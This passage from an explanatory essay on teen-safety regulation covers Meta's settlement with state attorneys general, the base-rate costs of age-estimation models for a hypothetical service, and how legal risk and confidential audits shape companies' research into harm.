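The Meta settlement leaves open how far American law can go. Because Meta agreed to the terms, no court had to decide whether a state could impose them on a company that refused and claimed a right to free expression. Still, Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that by asking the court to approve the terms, Meta had admitted that law enforcers can regulate platform design.

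Protections for teenagers have another drawback, because a service has to know which users are teenagers. Suppose that two million of the invented service's 20 million daily users are under 18, and that an age-estimation model correctly classifies 95% of them but misclassifies 5% of adults as minors. The service would miss 100,000 minors and restrict 900,000 adults, nearly a third of everyone the model classified as under 18. Those adults would have to accept the limits or prove their age, perhaps with an identity document or a face scan. Some would rather stop using the service than give up their anonymity, especially if they use it to discuss an illness or criticise an employer.

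The settlement requires Meta to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults within a year and to meet accuracy thresholds. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* points out that the attorneys general also gave up their child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs for its under-13 model.

This is a good reason to prefer, where possible, protections that don't require knowing users' ages. Pausing a feed after an hour until the user chooses to continue may help adults as much as teenagers. It is also much less burdensome than an identity check, so a service could offer it to everyone and keep age checks for restrictions that would be unreasonable for adults.

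### Evidence that may end up in court

If only lawsuits could hold companies responsible, the lawyers' worry about creating evidence would give a cynical company good reason to measure nothing.

A legal duty to assess risk changes that calculation, because failing to look for risks can itself be a breach. The Commission, for example, accused TikTok of disregarding night-time use. The possible fine is large enough to matter, since 6% of Meta's turnover could exceed €12 billion, according to TechCentral.ie. But a company may discount a fine that is years away and may never come, especially if a damaging document could reach a jury sooner.

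Legislators could let courts reduce damages for a company that promptly reported the results of its harm research to its regulator and acted on them. This would be fairer than barring all harm research from court, which would also protect a company that found serious harm and kept quiet.

Confidential audits might also encourage staff to be frank, because they could give auditors raw data without expecting to see it in a newspaper. The public would still need enough information to judge whether the audits work. The invented service could publish its yearly rate of bad experiences, the holdout's rate, and the number of people who answered, and give the auditor the supporting documents. If the service stopped publishing these figures, people outside it would at least notice.
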